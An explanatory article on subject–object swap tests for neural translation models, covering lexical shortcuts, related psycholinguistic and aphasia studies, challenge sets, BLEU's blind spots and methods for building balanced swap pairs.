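# Subject–object swap tests: do neural translation models use syntax or lexical shortcuts?

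## What does a subject–object swap test ask of a translation system?

A subject–object swap test checks whether a machine translation system works out who did what from the grammar of a sentence or guesses it from the words. The test consists of paired sentences. Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, give this English pair with its French translations:

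- "The president thanks the minister." → "Le président remercie le ministre."
- "The minister thanks the president." → "Le ministre remercie le président."

The two English sentences contain the same five words, and both describe something that could easily happen, but a correct French translation of one is wrong for the other. A system that received only an unordered collection of the words (a "bag of words") would have identical input for both sentences. Unless it guessed at random, it would produce the same output for both and get at least one wrong. A system that flipped a coin for each sentence would get half of the sentences right on average, but both members of a pair right only a quarter of the time. To get whole pairs right reliably, a system must use word order, because nothing else distinguishes the two sentences.

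### Grammar and lexical cues

In a plain active sentence, the *subject* names whoever performs the action, and the *object* names whoever or whatever undergoes it. A verb like "thank" requires both, and linguists call these required noun phrases the verb's *arguments*. In a passive sentence, the subject names whoever or whatever undergoes the action. In "The minister is thanked by the president", the minister is the subject, but the president does the thanking.

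The three main grammatical ways to show these roles are word order, case marking and agreement. English relies mostly on word order, with the subject before the verb. Russian relies more on case marking, a change in the form of the noun. "Sobaka ukusila koshku" means that the dog bit the cat, and "Sobaku ukusila koshka" means that the cat bit the dog, although the dog comes first both times. In agreement, the form of the verb matches the subject. Agreement in English mostly confirms what the word order already shows, but in the German sentence "Die Minister lobt die Präsidentin", it alone identifies the subject. Either noun phrase could be subject or object by its form, but the singular verb "lobt" (praises) shows that the president is praising the ministers. Agreement doesn't help with the president and the minister above, since both are singular.

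Bisazza and colleagues explain that languages that mark subject and object by position, such as English and Mandarin, tend to have rigid word order, while languages with case marking can use word order for other purposes, such as putting the topic first. Languages with flexible word order include Russian, Hungarian, Latin, Tamil and Turkish.

Often none of this grammar is needed to tell who did what. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, use the example "The dog chewed the bone". The meaning is obvious in any of the six possible orders of "dog", "chew" and "bone", because bones don't chew. This is a *semantic* cue, which shows the roles through the meanings of the words. Such cues can come from the combination of words rather than from any single word. Travelers are usually doers and maps usually aren't,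 yet given "map", "traveler" and "baffle", most people will conclude that the map baffled the traveler.

A *collocational* cue comes from words that usually occur together. In the European Parliament, speakers routinely thank the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report. The meanings of the words also allow a rapporteur to thank someone else, but in training data drawn from those debates, "rapporteur" will appear after "thank" far more often than before it.

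Together these are *lexical cues*, and a system that assigns roles from them instead of from the grammar is taking a *lexical shortcut*. The shortcut gives the right answer for the dog and the bone, and the translation doesn't reveal that the system used it. It fails on surprising statements ("The bone chewed the dog") and on reversible ones, such as Mahowald and colleagues' example "Ray helped Lu". They note that descriptions of what people do to each other are often reversible.

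Swap pairs use reversible sentences, so word meaning favors neither reading by much. Some collocational preference may remain. For example, ministers may thank presidents more often in the training text than presidents thank ministers. The test needs both sentences of the pair because a system that follows such a preference gains on one and loses on the other.

### What a translation model has to work with

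A neural translation model is a large mathematical function that takes a sentence in one language and produces a sentence in another, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training uses sentences that people have already translated to set the values of the model's many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Bisazza and colleagues used up to 1.9 million English–French sentence pairs from Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings.

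For each pair, the model receives the English sentence *x* and the beginning of the French translation, and computes a probability for every possible next French word. The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the actual next word becomes more probable. Over a translation with words *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, it raises the sum

log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) + … + log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*).

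In the example with the president and the minister, the result depends almost entirely on the second term. After "Le", the model has to favor either "président" or "ministre", and that choice largely determines where the other noun goes.

That formula contains no terms for subjects or objects. Training rewards the use of any information that makes the next word easier to predict. If lexical cues are enough for most training sentences, a model can do well using them, and the training method alone doesn't show whether it also learned the grammar.

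The design of the model also matters, because the model needs some way to represent word order. Bisazza and colleagues compared two designs. The older one, a *BiLSTM* (bidirectional long short-term memory network), is a recurrent network that processes the sentence word by word, once from left to right and once from right to left. In each pass, it computes its internal state at each step from the state at the previous step, so word order is built into the computation.

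A *Transformer*, the design that overtook recurrent models in general translation quality, processes all the words in parallel. Its designers have to supply the order as a separate signal. In the version that Bisazza and colleagues used, each word enters as a sum of two lists of numbers,

input at position *i* = *e*(word) + *p*(*i*),

where *e* encodes which word it is and *p* encodes its place. "President" enters as *e*(president) + *p*(2) in the first sentence of the pair and as *e*(president) + *p*(5) in the second. Take away the *p* terms and both sentences produce exactly the same collection of inputs, so the Transformer would be stuck with a bag of words. With the *p* terms the information is there, but training still has to produce a model that uses it. Other researchers had linked the lack of recurrence to a limited ability to capture hierarchical structure, so it wasn't obvious that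 a Transformer would do as well as a BiLSTM here.

### Reversible sentences in psychology

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. A child or a patient who understands "The boy is eating the apple" may be relying on grammar or on common sense. To tell which, psychologists used *semantically reversible* sentences, which Stromswold defines in *Why Children Understand and Misunderstand Sentences* as sentences that stay plausible when the doer and undergoer trade places. Dan Slobin was testing children with such sentences by 1966.

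English-speaking children of 18 months can tell a simple active sentence such as "Cookie Monster is washing Big Bird" from its reverse, but passives are harder. Stromswold describes a 1970 study by Thomas Bever in which children aged three and a half understood active sentences almost perfectly, whether or not they were reversible. They did better than chance on passives that common sense could settle, but were at chance on reversible passives. Four-year-olds interpreted passives as if they were active. Bever proposed that they had learned the usual English pattern, in which the doer comes first, and were applying it everywhere.

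The distinction between those two kinds of failure also applies to machines. Someone who guesses gets about half of the reversible passives right, while someone who always takes the first noun as the doer gets all of them wrong and all of the actives right. The first-noun strategy would also get the president and minister pair right. So a correct pair of this kind is good evidence that a system uses word order, but the rule it follows could be very crude.

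*Dissociation of Algorithmic and Heuristic Processes in Language Comprehension* (Caramazza and Zurif, 1976) is the best-known study of adults. Caramazza and Zurif tested fifteen men with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage: five with Broca's aphasia (halting speech with little grammar), five with conduction aphasia (marked trouble repeating what they hear) and five with Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but empty speech). Five patients without brain damage were controls. Each man heard a sentence and chose between two pictures. In some sentences, the meanings of the words showed who did what, as in "The apple that the boy is eating is red". Others were reversible, meaning either noun could plausibly be the one acting, as in "The cat that the dog is biting is black".

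The wrong picture sometimes changed only the color or the action, which a listener can catch without any grammar. The critical trials were those where it reversed the roles. There the Broca's and conduction patients scored about 90% when meaning could help them and fell to chance when it couldn't. (The Wernicke's patients showed no pattern that the experimenters could interpret.)

This parallel is close because doctors had regarded both groups as having fairly good comprehension. Caramazza and Berndt (1978), in *Semantic and Syntactic Processes in Aphasia*, suggested that patients may have given this impression by relying on redundant cues to meaning in the sentence or its surroundings, and ordinary conversation is full of such cues.

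Each group score on the critical trials rests on only ten answers, though, because each patient heard just two sentences for each combination of sentence type and wrong picture. Caramazza and Zurif's argument that syntax depends on the front language area of the brain has not held up well either. Vercesi, Sabnis and colleagues (2020), in *The role of the l-IPS in the comprehension of reversible and irreversible sentences*, cite a later study of a large group of patients in which role-reversal errors were associated with damage further back, in the temporo-parietal cortex, and not with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus. The method has lasted better, and Vercesi and colleagues built their own experiment on reversible sentences.

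### Challenge sets in machine translation

Translation researchers developed a similar kind of test, the *challenge set*, which is built to probe one specific ability. They normally evaluate a system on a *general test set*, which consists of sentences held out at random from the same kind of text as the training data. The earliest example of a challenge set cited in *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (King and Falkedal, 1990).

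The idea became more important when neural systems became good enough that average scores no longer showed what was still going wrong. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences by hand, in 26 categories, each aimed at a point where French grammar differs from English. With two exceptions, they chose words that occurred at least 100 times in their training data, to keep rare words from affecting the result.

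Three bilingual native speakers of French then answered one yes-or-no question about each translation. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the question was whether the French verb agreed with its subject, the plural "calls", despite the singular "mother" in between. Other mistakes in the sentence didn't count. All three judges agreed on 89% of the outputs.

They compared three systems of their own with Google's public neural system as of December 2016. One of their systems was also neural, and the other two were phrase-based, an older technology that assembles a translation from stored fragments. The table shows the results beside BLEU, an automatic score based on short word sequences shared with a reference translation. They measured BLEU on a general test set for their own three systems.

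| System | Challenge set success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based, first version | 31% | 34.2 |
| Phrase-based, more French text | 32% | 36.5 |
| Neural, their own | 53% | 36.9 |
| Neural, Google | 68% | not measured |

Adding French text improved the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but barely improved its challenge-set score. Switching to a neural system raised the challenge-set score by 21 percentage points, although BLEU rose by only 0.4. The exact percentages are imprecise because the set has only 108 sentences, but a 21-point gap is hard to attribute to noise.

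One category looks a lot like a swap test. "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", because the French verb takes the missed person as its subject. All four systems failed all three sentences of this type. But a system can identify the English roles correctly and still fail here because it hasn't learned this about "manquer". "Thank" and "remercier" arrange their arguments in the same way, so a system that swaps the president and the minister has probably got the roles wrong.

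Hand-built tests like this have since become routine. WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference, scheduled its "test suites" task for the eighth year in a row, and contributors can now specify the prompt.

In 2021, Bisazza and colleagues brought reversible sentences into a challenge set, with 7,200 simple sentences, each accompanied by its reverse. Their main goal was to find out whether languages with free word order are harder to translate, so they compared models trained to translate artificially rearranged versions of English into French. In most of these versions, copying the source order into French would fail. Similar scores on a general test set could mean that the models coped well with flexible word order, or equally that they relied on lexical cues and hardly needed the order. Bisazza and colleagues built the swap pairs to distinguish these explanations.

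## Why can an ordinary test set hide reliance on word associations?

In most sentences people write, grammar and word meanings lead to the same answer about who did what. A correct translation of "The dog chewed the bone" therefore doesn't show which of the two a system used. The grammatical cues in such a sentence are *redundant*, meaning a reader could understand it without them. The more common such sentences are, the more an ordinary test set can hide a system's reliance on word associations.

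### How often the words are enough

*Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people could identify the subject without grammatical cues. It is the final version of the study that the dog and bone example came from. The researchers selected verbs with exactly one subject and one object from a grammatically annotated collection of English web text. They reduced each clause to a "triad" of the verb, the main noun of the subject and the main noun of the object, and removed any endings that could reveal the roles. Participants saw the verb followed by the two nouns in random order and clicked on the noun that named the doer. The practice item was "chewed bone dog".

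The researchers left out every clause with a pronoun as subject or object, because forms like "he" and "him" show which is the subject and which is the object. This removed 3,655 clauses, about 85% of the sample. After further filtering and light editing, they had between 500 and 589 triads for each round of the experiment. The Russian version used 500 triads, with nouns in their dictionary form and verbs in the infinitive.

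The study had 484 participants, 395 for four rounds in English and 89 for one in Russian. Excluding non-native speakers and people who failed simple checks left 408 sets of answers. Random guessing would average 50%. English speakers averaged about 89%, with little difference between rounds, and Russian speakers 86.7%.

These averages combine many easy triads with a few very hard ones. For about 70% of the English triads, more than nine in ten participants picked the right noun, but for about 5%, most picked the wrong one. The easiest triads had a living doer and a lifeless object ("guys cooked food"), and the hardest had the reverse ("shops have owners"). Triads in which both nouns were living were harder than those in which both were lifeless, probably because "Petrarch greets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura greets Petrarch", while a camera may require a reboot but a reboot is unlikely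 to require a camera.

The president and the minister, like Petrarch and Laura, are both living participants. Mahowald and colleagues sorted 1,090 English triads by whether the participants were living. Only 88 had two living participants, and some of those were not reversible, such as "Johnson deployed troops". An ordinary sample of text therefore contains few clauses that resemble a swap pair.

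The word "do-er" in the instructions may have confused some participants, so the researchers also ran a version in which people built a sentence by placing the nouns on either side of the verb. The results for nouns were similar, about 86% in English and 88% in Russian.

A translation model has only text, without the experience people bring to this task. To test how well the subject can be identified from text alone, Mahowald and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether the first noun in a triad was the subject, using 30 languages from eight families. The networks received each of the three words as a list of 300 numbers from fastText, a tool that derives such lists from how words occur in Wikipedia. On triads held out from training, the median accuracy was 87%, ranging from 65% on one Chinese corpus to 99% on a Hungarian one.

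The match with the human scores is partly a coincidence. FastText has no separate entries for dictionary forms, so the nouns kept their endings, and in a language like Hungarian the network could identify the subject and object from the case marking. The network averaged 89% on languages with case marking and 82% on languages without it. The 82% figure is the better estimate of the score achievable from word associations alone. It may be a little low, because the poor Chinese scores probably reflect a weakness of fastText with Chinese characters.

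### What the figures leave out

Mahowald and colleagues call their accuracies "approximate lower bounds" for two reasons. Participants saw only three words, while a reader normally also has the adjectives, the rest of the sentence and the preceding text, any of which may show which noun is the subject and which is the object. They also left out clauses with pronouns, which ought to be easy.

The first reason is convincing, but the second needs qualifying, because pronouns are easy only when their form shows whether they are subject or object. In a sentence-building experiment, participants got 92% of the pronoun items right. When the researchers replaced each telltale form with a neutral one such as "he/him", accuracy fell to 84%, about the same as for nouns. So pronouns raise the share of clauses in which word order is redundant, but not the share in which word meaning is enough.

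The Russian data show how large that difference can be. In a sample of 194 clauses with pronouns and endings intact, the forms of the words settled the roles in 86.6%. If people can guess the remaining 13.4% as well as they guessed the triads, the total is

0.866 + 0.134 × 0.867 ≈ 0.98.

A system that ignored Russian word order but used the endings could therefore get about 98% of these clauses right, while one that ignored both would get about 87% right.

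The triads also make the task easier because participants knew which word was the verb and which two nouns belonged to it, and had only two answers to choose from. A whole sentence may have several verbs, and its nouns may sit inside prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses. Someone who couldn't rely on grammar would first have to work out which words belong together. Mahowald and colleagues therefore limit their claim to subject–verb–object triads and don't offer it as a measure of how redundant grammar is in general.

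In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained T5, a language model, to put scrambled sentences back in order, using 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia with six scrambled versions of each. Given a scrambled question about how India would fare if Donald Trump became president of the United States, the model produced a plausible question with a different meaning, about how the United States would fare if Trump became president of India.

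They also tested the model on two types of short artificial sentences, with 1,000 of each. In the first type, agreement or the meanings of the words showed which noun was the subject, as in "Sam throws the rock". In the second, neither did, as in "Sam beats John". The model restored the original order 94.8% of the time for the first type and 50.6% for the second. An average over a natural mixture of the two would look good and hide a complete failure on the second.

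The mixture varies with the kind of text. The subject-picking networks scored 90% on the corpus of English web text and 85% on one that mixed several genres. The mixture might differ again in parliamentary debates, where people constantly thank, answer and support each other.

### How little a reversal costs

Mahowald and colleagues put the share of clauses in which the words aren't enough at roughly 10–15%. Suppose it is 12%, and a translation system that knows no grammar flips a coin on those clauses. It gets

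0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.94

of the clauses right and reverses the roles in the other 6%.

This may overstate the system's accuracy, because when the words suggest the wrong answer, a guess based on them is worse than a coin flip. The English-speaking participants made errors on about 11% of the triads. A system that guessed from the words as well as they did would reverse the same share of such clauses.

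Neither rate would do much damage to an automatic score. Take a system that translates into English, and suppose that the reference translation is this 20-word sentence:

- "After a long debate on the new budget, the president thanked the minister for the work of the past year."

The system produces the same sentence with "president" and "minister" exchanged. BLEU compares runs of one to four words in the output with those in the reference. The table shows how many runs still match after the exchange, ignoring punctuation. For comparison, the last column shows the matches for an output that has the roles right but uses "lengthy" for "long" and "efforts" for "work".

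| Length of run | Runs in the output | Found in the reference: roles reversed | Found in the reference: two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 words | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| 3 words | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 words | 17 | 10 | 10 |

All 20 words survive the reversal, as do 17 of the 19 two-word runs. Even "the minister" and "the president" still count as matches, since both occur somewhere in the reference. When the output is as long as the reference, BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares:

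(20/20 × 17/19 × 12/18 × 10/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.77,

or 77 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The output with the two synonyms, which any reader would accept, gets 73. So the translation that has the wrong person doing the thanking scores higher than the one that is right.

The effect on a whole test set is smaller still, because most sentences don't contain the error. Suppose every sentence has 20 words and one clause like this one, and the system's only mistake is reversing 6% of the clauses. Its BLEU score would be 98.7. With the same proportional loss, a system that scores about 37, like the neural system that Isabelle and colleagues built, would lose about half a point. If 11% of the clauses were reversed, it would lose about 0.9 points. Real losses would probably be lower, since many sentences contain no clause with two full nouns.

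Half a point is not negligible, since that neural system led the better phrase-based one by about as much. But a difference of that size can have many causes, and nobody who saw only the total score would trace it to subjects and objects.

### Sufficient cues and cues in use

In most sentences, the words alone, without their order, are enough to tell the subject from the object. This makes it possible for a model to rely on word associations, and hard to detect with an ordinary test set, but it doesn't show that a particular model does so. In English, word order also gives the right answer for nearly all of the clauses that the words would settle, so a model that learned from both could have come to depend on either, or on some mixture.

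English speakers, for example, can guess the subject from the words about 89% of the time, yet they easily understand a headline about a man who bit a dog. They don't rely on grammar alone, either. Mahowald and colleagues cite evidence that people who hear a sentence like "The bone chewed the dog" sometimes assume the speaker misspoke and choose the plausible meaning.

The same difficulty arises throughout machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates it with a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are larger than the moons and the two appear in different places. The network could therefore tell them apart equally well by shape, number of white pixels or location. No number of test pictures of the same kind can show which rule it uses. A standard network turned out to use location, which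 became clear only with pictures that broke the pattern. The test pictures also have to break the right pattern. Varying the size of the shapes at random would expose a network that counts pixels, but one that uses location would still pass.

A test can break the pattern for subjects and objects in two ways. It can remove the lexical cues, as in "Ray helped Lu", or make them conflict with the grammar, as in "The bone chewed the dog". A crude model shows how much more informative these clauses are than ordinary ones. Suppose a system goes by the words in a share *r* of clauses, chosen at random, and by the grammar in the rest. Suppose also that when it goes by the words, it is wrong on 11% of ordinary clauses, as the English speakers were. Its expected accuracy is then 1 − 0.11*r* on ordinary clauses, 1 − 0.5*r* where the cues are absent and 1 − *r* where they conflict with the grammar.

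| How often the system goes by the words | Ordinary clauses | Cues removed | Cues opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (*r* = 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the time (*r* = 0.5) | 94.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Always (*r* = 1) | 89% | 50% | 0% |

A real system presumably weighs the cues against each other instead of switching between them, but the comparison should roughly hold. On ordinary clauses, a system with perfect grammar and one with none differ by only 11 points, and a score like BLEU would shrink that gap further.

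Sentences in which syntax and word associations conflict give the widest spread in results, but errors on them are harder to interpret. When a system puts the bone and the dog back in their usual roles, it makes a correction that people also make, and such sentences are rare in any training text. Reversible sentences avoid this problem because both versions are plausible.

Scrambling the words of a sentence is a popular alternative, but it answers a different question. If a model still performs well on scrambled input, the words were enough for that task. The model may nevertheless use word order when it is available. Chen and colleagues looked at this with RoBERTa, a language model, on seven tasks. For each sentence *s* and scrambled version *t*, they estimated

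log₂ [*p*(*s* | *t*) / *p*(*s*)],

which measures how much more probable the original sentence becomes once its words are known. The higher this value, the more often RoBERTa gave the same answer to the scrambled sentence as to the original. The estimate of the overall effect is imprecise (the interval just includes zero), and the tasks differed widely. Scrambling hardly mattered for judging whether a film review was positive, but it mattered a great deal for questions about cause and effect.

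Other models depend heavily on word order despite the redundancy. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) found that full scrambling cut two multilingual models' accuracy at filling in missing words by more than 90%. Filling in missing words differs from working out who did what, so the result doesn't settle how these models assign roles. For translation, Bisazza and colleagues found that randomly ordering subject, verb and object barely lowered scores on ordinary Europarl sentences, and they needed the swap pairs to find out why.

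A translation system that fails on swap pairs is not reliably using grammar to assign roles, but it may still have learned some grammar. Researchers first met this ambiguity in patients who failed on reversible sentences. Matchin, den Ouden and colleagues (2023), in *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia*, recount that results from the 1970s led many to conclude that people with Broca's aphasia had lost their grammar. In the 1980s, other researchers found that such patients had kept most of their ability to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and proposed that they still had the grammar but had trouble using it to work out the meaning.

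## How are swap pairs built?

Bisazza and colleagues needed thousands of reversible sentences with dependable French translations, and Isabelle and colleagues had managed 108 by hand. So they used a small *synchronous context-free grammar*, a set of rules that builds a sentence and its translation at the same time. Every rule has an English half and a French half. In simplified form, the two main rules would look like this:

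- A thanks B. | A remercie B.
- A does not thank B. | A ne remercie pas B.

Further rules replace A and B with noun phrases in both languages at once ("the president" | "le président"). If the rules are correct, all the translations are correct too.

### The 7,200 sentences

The grammar has ten nouns: president, minister, commissioner, secretary, candidate, teacher, student, man, woman and child. Its ten verbs are thank, welcome, invite, support, defend, respect, represent, replace, attack and exploit. Every sentence has a subject, a verb in the present tense and an object. Nouns can be singular or plural, and half of the sentences are negative, such as "The teacher does not respect the student." These choices multiply to the published total:

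| Choice | Options | Sentences so far |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 10 nouns | 10 |
| Object | the 9 other nouns | 90 |
| Singular or plural, for each noun | 4 combinations | 360 |
| Verb | 10 verbs | 3,600 |
| Affirmative or negative | 2 | 7,200 |

The 7,200 sentences include the reverse of every sentence, so they form 3,600 swap pairs. Because the grammar produces every combination, each noun is the subject of 720 sentences and the object of another 720. A system that tends to treat certain nouns, such as "president", as subjects therefore gains no overall advantage.

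Bisazza and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or the object of any of the verbs. All ten nouns refer to people, so a model can't identify the subject from word meanings alone, as it could in "The dog chewed the bone".

They also looked for words with little translation ambiguity. An automatic score compares the output with one reference translation, so a system that picks a different but equally good French word loses points for a reason unrelated to subjects and objects. "Thank" is a safe choice because "remercier" is the obvious translation. "Teacher" and "welcome" are less safe because the set uses "enseignant" and "saluer", where a good translator might write "professeur" and "accueillir".

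The words also had to be common in Europarl, the training corpus, because otherwise a wrong translation might only show that the model had never learned the word. Most occur thousands of times, and the rarest occurs about 80 times.

Finally, the sentences are short. The subject and verb are close together, with no noun between them to cause confusion, as "mother" could in "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us". Errors are therefore unlikely to come from length or complexity, but we can infer little from a good score about how a model handles long sentences.

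### Three other ways to build a set

**Word lists for object-first sentences.** German allows the object to come first, as in "Den Ball bringt das Kind" (the child brings the ball). Choshen and Abend (2022), in *Enhancing the Transformer Decoder with Transition-based Syntax*, used short lists of nouns and verbs to build 99 such sentences. With masculine nouns, "der" marks the subject and "den" the object, while "das" and "die" can introduce either. This let them control which noun carried the information:

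| Case shows the role of | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | Den Ball bringt das Kind | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 |
| Subject only | Das Pferd drängt der Hund (the dog urges the horse) | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Both | Den Ball bringt der Hund | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 |

A native speaker of German checked that the sentences were correct and kept their meaning when the nouns changed places. Because the meaning stays the same, these are not swap pairs in the usual sense. For example, "Der Hund drängt das Pferd" and "Das Pferd drängt der Hund" have the same English translation, because each article moves with its noun.

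The lists control case well, but the meanings of the words often indicate which noun is the subject. In 54 of the 99 sentences, the subject is a person or a dog and the object is a ball, a stone or a table. A system that knew no German grammar could get these right from word meaning alone, since a ball can't bring a child. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a system uses grammar. Failure is more informative because the word meanings favored the right answer.

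**Automatic swapping.** *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) took real English sentences from a *treebank*, a collection of text annotated for grammar. A program found verbs whose subject and direct object were both nouns, not pronouns. It swapped the two nouns if they agreed in number and neither was part of a compound or a full name.

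This gives natural vocabulary and varied sentences with almost no effort, but the results are often absurd. Perhaps two of the ten sentences in the paper's random sample of real output still make sense. The paper's running example is "The onion chopped the chef", and the sample includes "A hand raises her girl". Adjectives stay in place when their nouns move, so one sentence has "a moving energy" exchanging "its kinetic body" for potential energy.

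This was not a problem for Papadimitriou and colleagues, who wanted to see how the language model BERT represents a noun when word order contradicts expectations and did not need translations. A translation test needs reference translations, and the program can't just swap the same two nouns in a French reference, because articles, adjectives and verbs may have to change as well. Somebody would therefore have to translate sentences like the one about the hand that raises her girl. Errors would also be hard to interpret, as they are for the sentence about the bone that chewed the dog.

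**Templates for inference.** In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Reinig and Markert (2023), in *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?*, built a large German set for this task. For "Der Arzt warnt den Kunden" (the doctor warns the client), they generated two continuations:

- "Der Kunde warnt den Arzt" reverses the roles, so it doesn't follow.
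- "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt" puts the object first but keeps the meaning, so it follows.

The swap pairs use 50 verbs and 144 nouns. All the nouns refer to people, and more than half are first names. The pairs exclude symmetric verbs such as "heiraten" (marry), because if X marries Y, then Y marries X, so swapping the subject and object doesn't change the meaning. They also exclude embedded clauses, where German puts a direct object before the subject only about 1% of the time, compared with about 14% in main clauses.

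The most useful step to copy was listing the possible combinations of gender, number and proper names and discarding eight in which the grammar doesn't show which noun is the subject. For example, "Die Freundin begrüßt David" can mean that the friend greets David or that David greets the friend. Random sampling from the remaining seventeen patterns gave 16,971 starting sentences, excluding duplicates.

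In this set, every object-first continuation follows from its starting sentence and no subject-first one does, so a model trained on part of the set could learn to answer from word order alone. Reinig and Markert noticed this and built an additional set of object-first continuations with reversed roles ("Den Arzt warnt der Kunde"), which don't follow.

| Method | What it controls | What it lets through |
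|---|---|---|
| Synchronous grammar (Bisazza and colleagues) | Vocabulary, translations, how often each noun fills each role | Uneven expectations about who does what; agreement when the nouns differ in number |
| Word lists (Choshen and Abend) | Which noun shows its case | Objects that could hardly be subjects |
| Automatic swapping (Papadimitriou and colleagues) | Same words, same number, real contexts | Absurd sentences, stranded adjectives, no translations |
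| Inference templates (Reinig and Markert) | Gender, number, case, ambiguous patterns | A link between word order and the right answer, in the main set |

The grammar is the best of the four starting points for testing translation, because it supplies both plausible reversals and their translations. Its weaknesses are also fairly easy to fix.

### When both readings are plausible but one is more expected

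A grammar that combines every noun with every verb will produce many swap pairs in which both sentences are possible but one is more likely than the other. For example, a commissioner is more likely to represent a child than a child is to represent a commissioner. "The teacher replaces the student" and its reverse also differ in likelihood.

A system that relies on word associations still gains nothing overall, but the set is not fully neutral. Some pairs remove the lexical cues, while in others the cues conflict with the grammar in one of the two sentences, so a single average combines both kinds of pair.

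One remedy is to balance the pairs using counts from the training text. Let *S* be the number of times a noun is the subject of a given verb, and *O* the number of times it is the object. For nouns A and B, a simple measure of the imbalance is

log [(*S*_A × *O*_B) / (*S*_B × *O*_A)].

A log ratio of zero means that neither direction is more expected. Suppose "president" appears in the corpus 30 times as the subject of "thank" and 60 times as its object, and "minister" appears 10 and 20 times. Both nouns are usually objects, but the ratio is (30 × 20) / (10 × 60) = 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the pair is balanced. Pairing "president" with "rapporteur", which has counts of 5 and 500, would give (30 × 500) / (5 × 60) = 50, so that pair should be excluded. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. The measure treats the two nouns as independent, so it would miss a fixed phrase that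 contains both.

Counts also don't show whether a rare event is implausible or just seldom discussed, so telling these apart requires plausibility judgments. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) uses plausibility scores from people and separates reversible pairs, such as "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback" and its reverse, from sentences like "The nanny tutored the boy", whose reverse is possible but unlikely. The example of the child representing the commissioner belongs in the second group.

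Language models can now do some of this screening. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) tests small models on the colors, materials, sizes and shapes of things. One language model wrote the test sentences, and a second judged the plausibility of each item four times. Only items that passed all four trials stayed in the set. The set also records how often each noun occurs in the training text. A filter for swap pairs would instead have to keep the pairs on which the judge's answers are split. The judge may share the tested system's associations, though, so people should still check a sample.

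If some imbalance remains, the simplest remedy is to report accuracy separately for the more expected and less expected sentences in each pair. A system that relies on grammar alone should do equally well on both. If a system scores 99% on the expected sentences and 90% on the others, word associations are probably influencing it.

### When the verb gives the subject away

Swapping the subject and object of "The president thanks the ministers" gives "The ministers thank the president". The swap also changes the verb from singular to plural, so the verb form alone identifies the subject. The nouns differ in number in half of the 3,600 pairs, and negative sentences contain the same clue in "does not" and "do not".

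So in ordinary English, a system that ignored word order completely could get all of those pairs right by matching the verb to the noun with the same number. If it flipped a coin for each sentence in the other half, its pair accuracy would be

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%,

instead of 25%. Using agreement is using grammar, so this isn't a lexical shortcut, but it would be a mistake to credit such a system with an understanding of word order.

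Bisazza and colleagues closed this gap in their altered versions of English by removing number agreement from the verbs. The version with syncretic case partly reopens it on purpose. Its endings show number but not role, and in the published example the verb "invited" carries a plural ending that matches its subject, "her sisters". If that holds throughout, the grammar determines the roles only in the half of the challenge set where the nouns differ in number, and the score for that version averages this half with one where the roles are undetermined.

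There are easier remedies for a set in unaltered English. Papadimitriou and colleagues accepted only nouns of the same number. The past tense also works, since "thanked" is the same for singular and plural. Reinig and Markert kept both kinds of sentence but scored the all-singular patterns separately from the mixed ones, which shows whether a system benefits from the extra clue. (Theirs didn't.)

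Later words in a sentence can also leak information. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of how language models handle rare words, usually cuts its agreement sentences right after the last word that marks agreement, because a later "offense" or "offenses" could reveal whether the subject is singular or plural. A translation system needs whole sentences, so swap pairs are better without anything after the object that refers to one of the nouns.

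### Few words and one construction

Seven thousand sentences provide less evidence than the number suggests, because each verb appears in 720 of them and each noun in 1,440. A system that has trouble with "exploit" may do badly on a tenth of the set. Adding new words helps more than adding combinations of the same words. Reinig and Markert's random sampling used each of their 50 verbs between 308 and 383 times. Reporting results for each verb is useful when the vocabulary is small, because readers can then see whether one or two words account for most of the errors.

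Test builders should recheck word frequencies whenever the amount of training data changes. Bisazza and colleagues also trained models on samples of 100,000 and 10,000 sentence pairs from the full 1.9 million. A word that occurs 80 times in the full corpus would appear about four times in the larger sample. In the smaller one, it would appear 80 × 10,000 / 1,900,000 ≈ 0.4 times on average, so it would probably be missing. Errors by models trained on the smallest sample may therefore reflect gaps in vocabulary as much as in grammar. A test set for models trained on different amounts of data should use words from the smallest sample.

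A model may split even a familiar word into several tokens, so nouns can differ in token count. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) avoids these differences by replacing some nouns with single-token ones, while keeping the sentences plausible. In one sentence, "gnome" became "bear".

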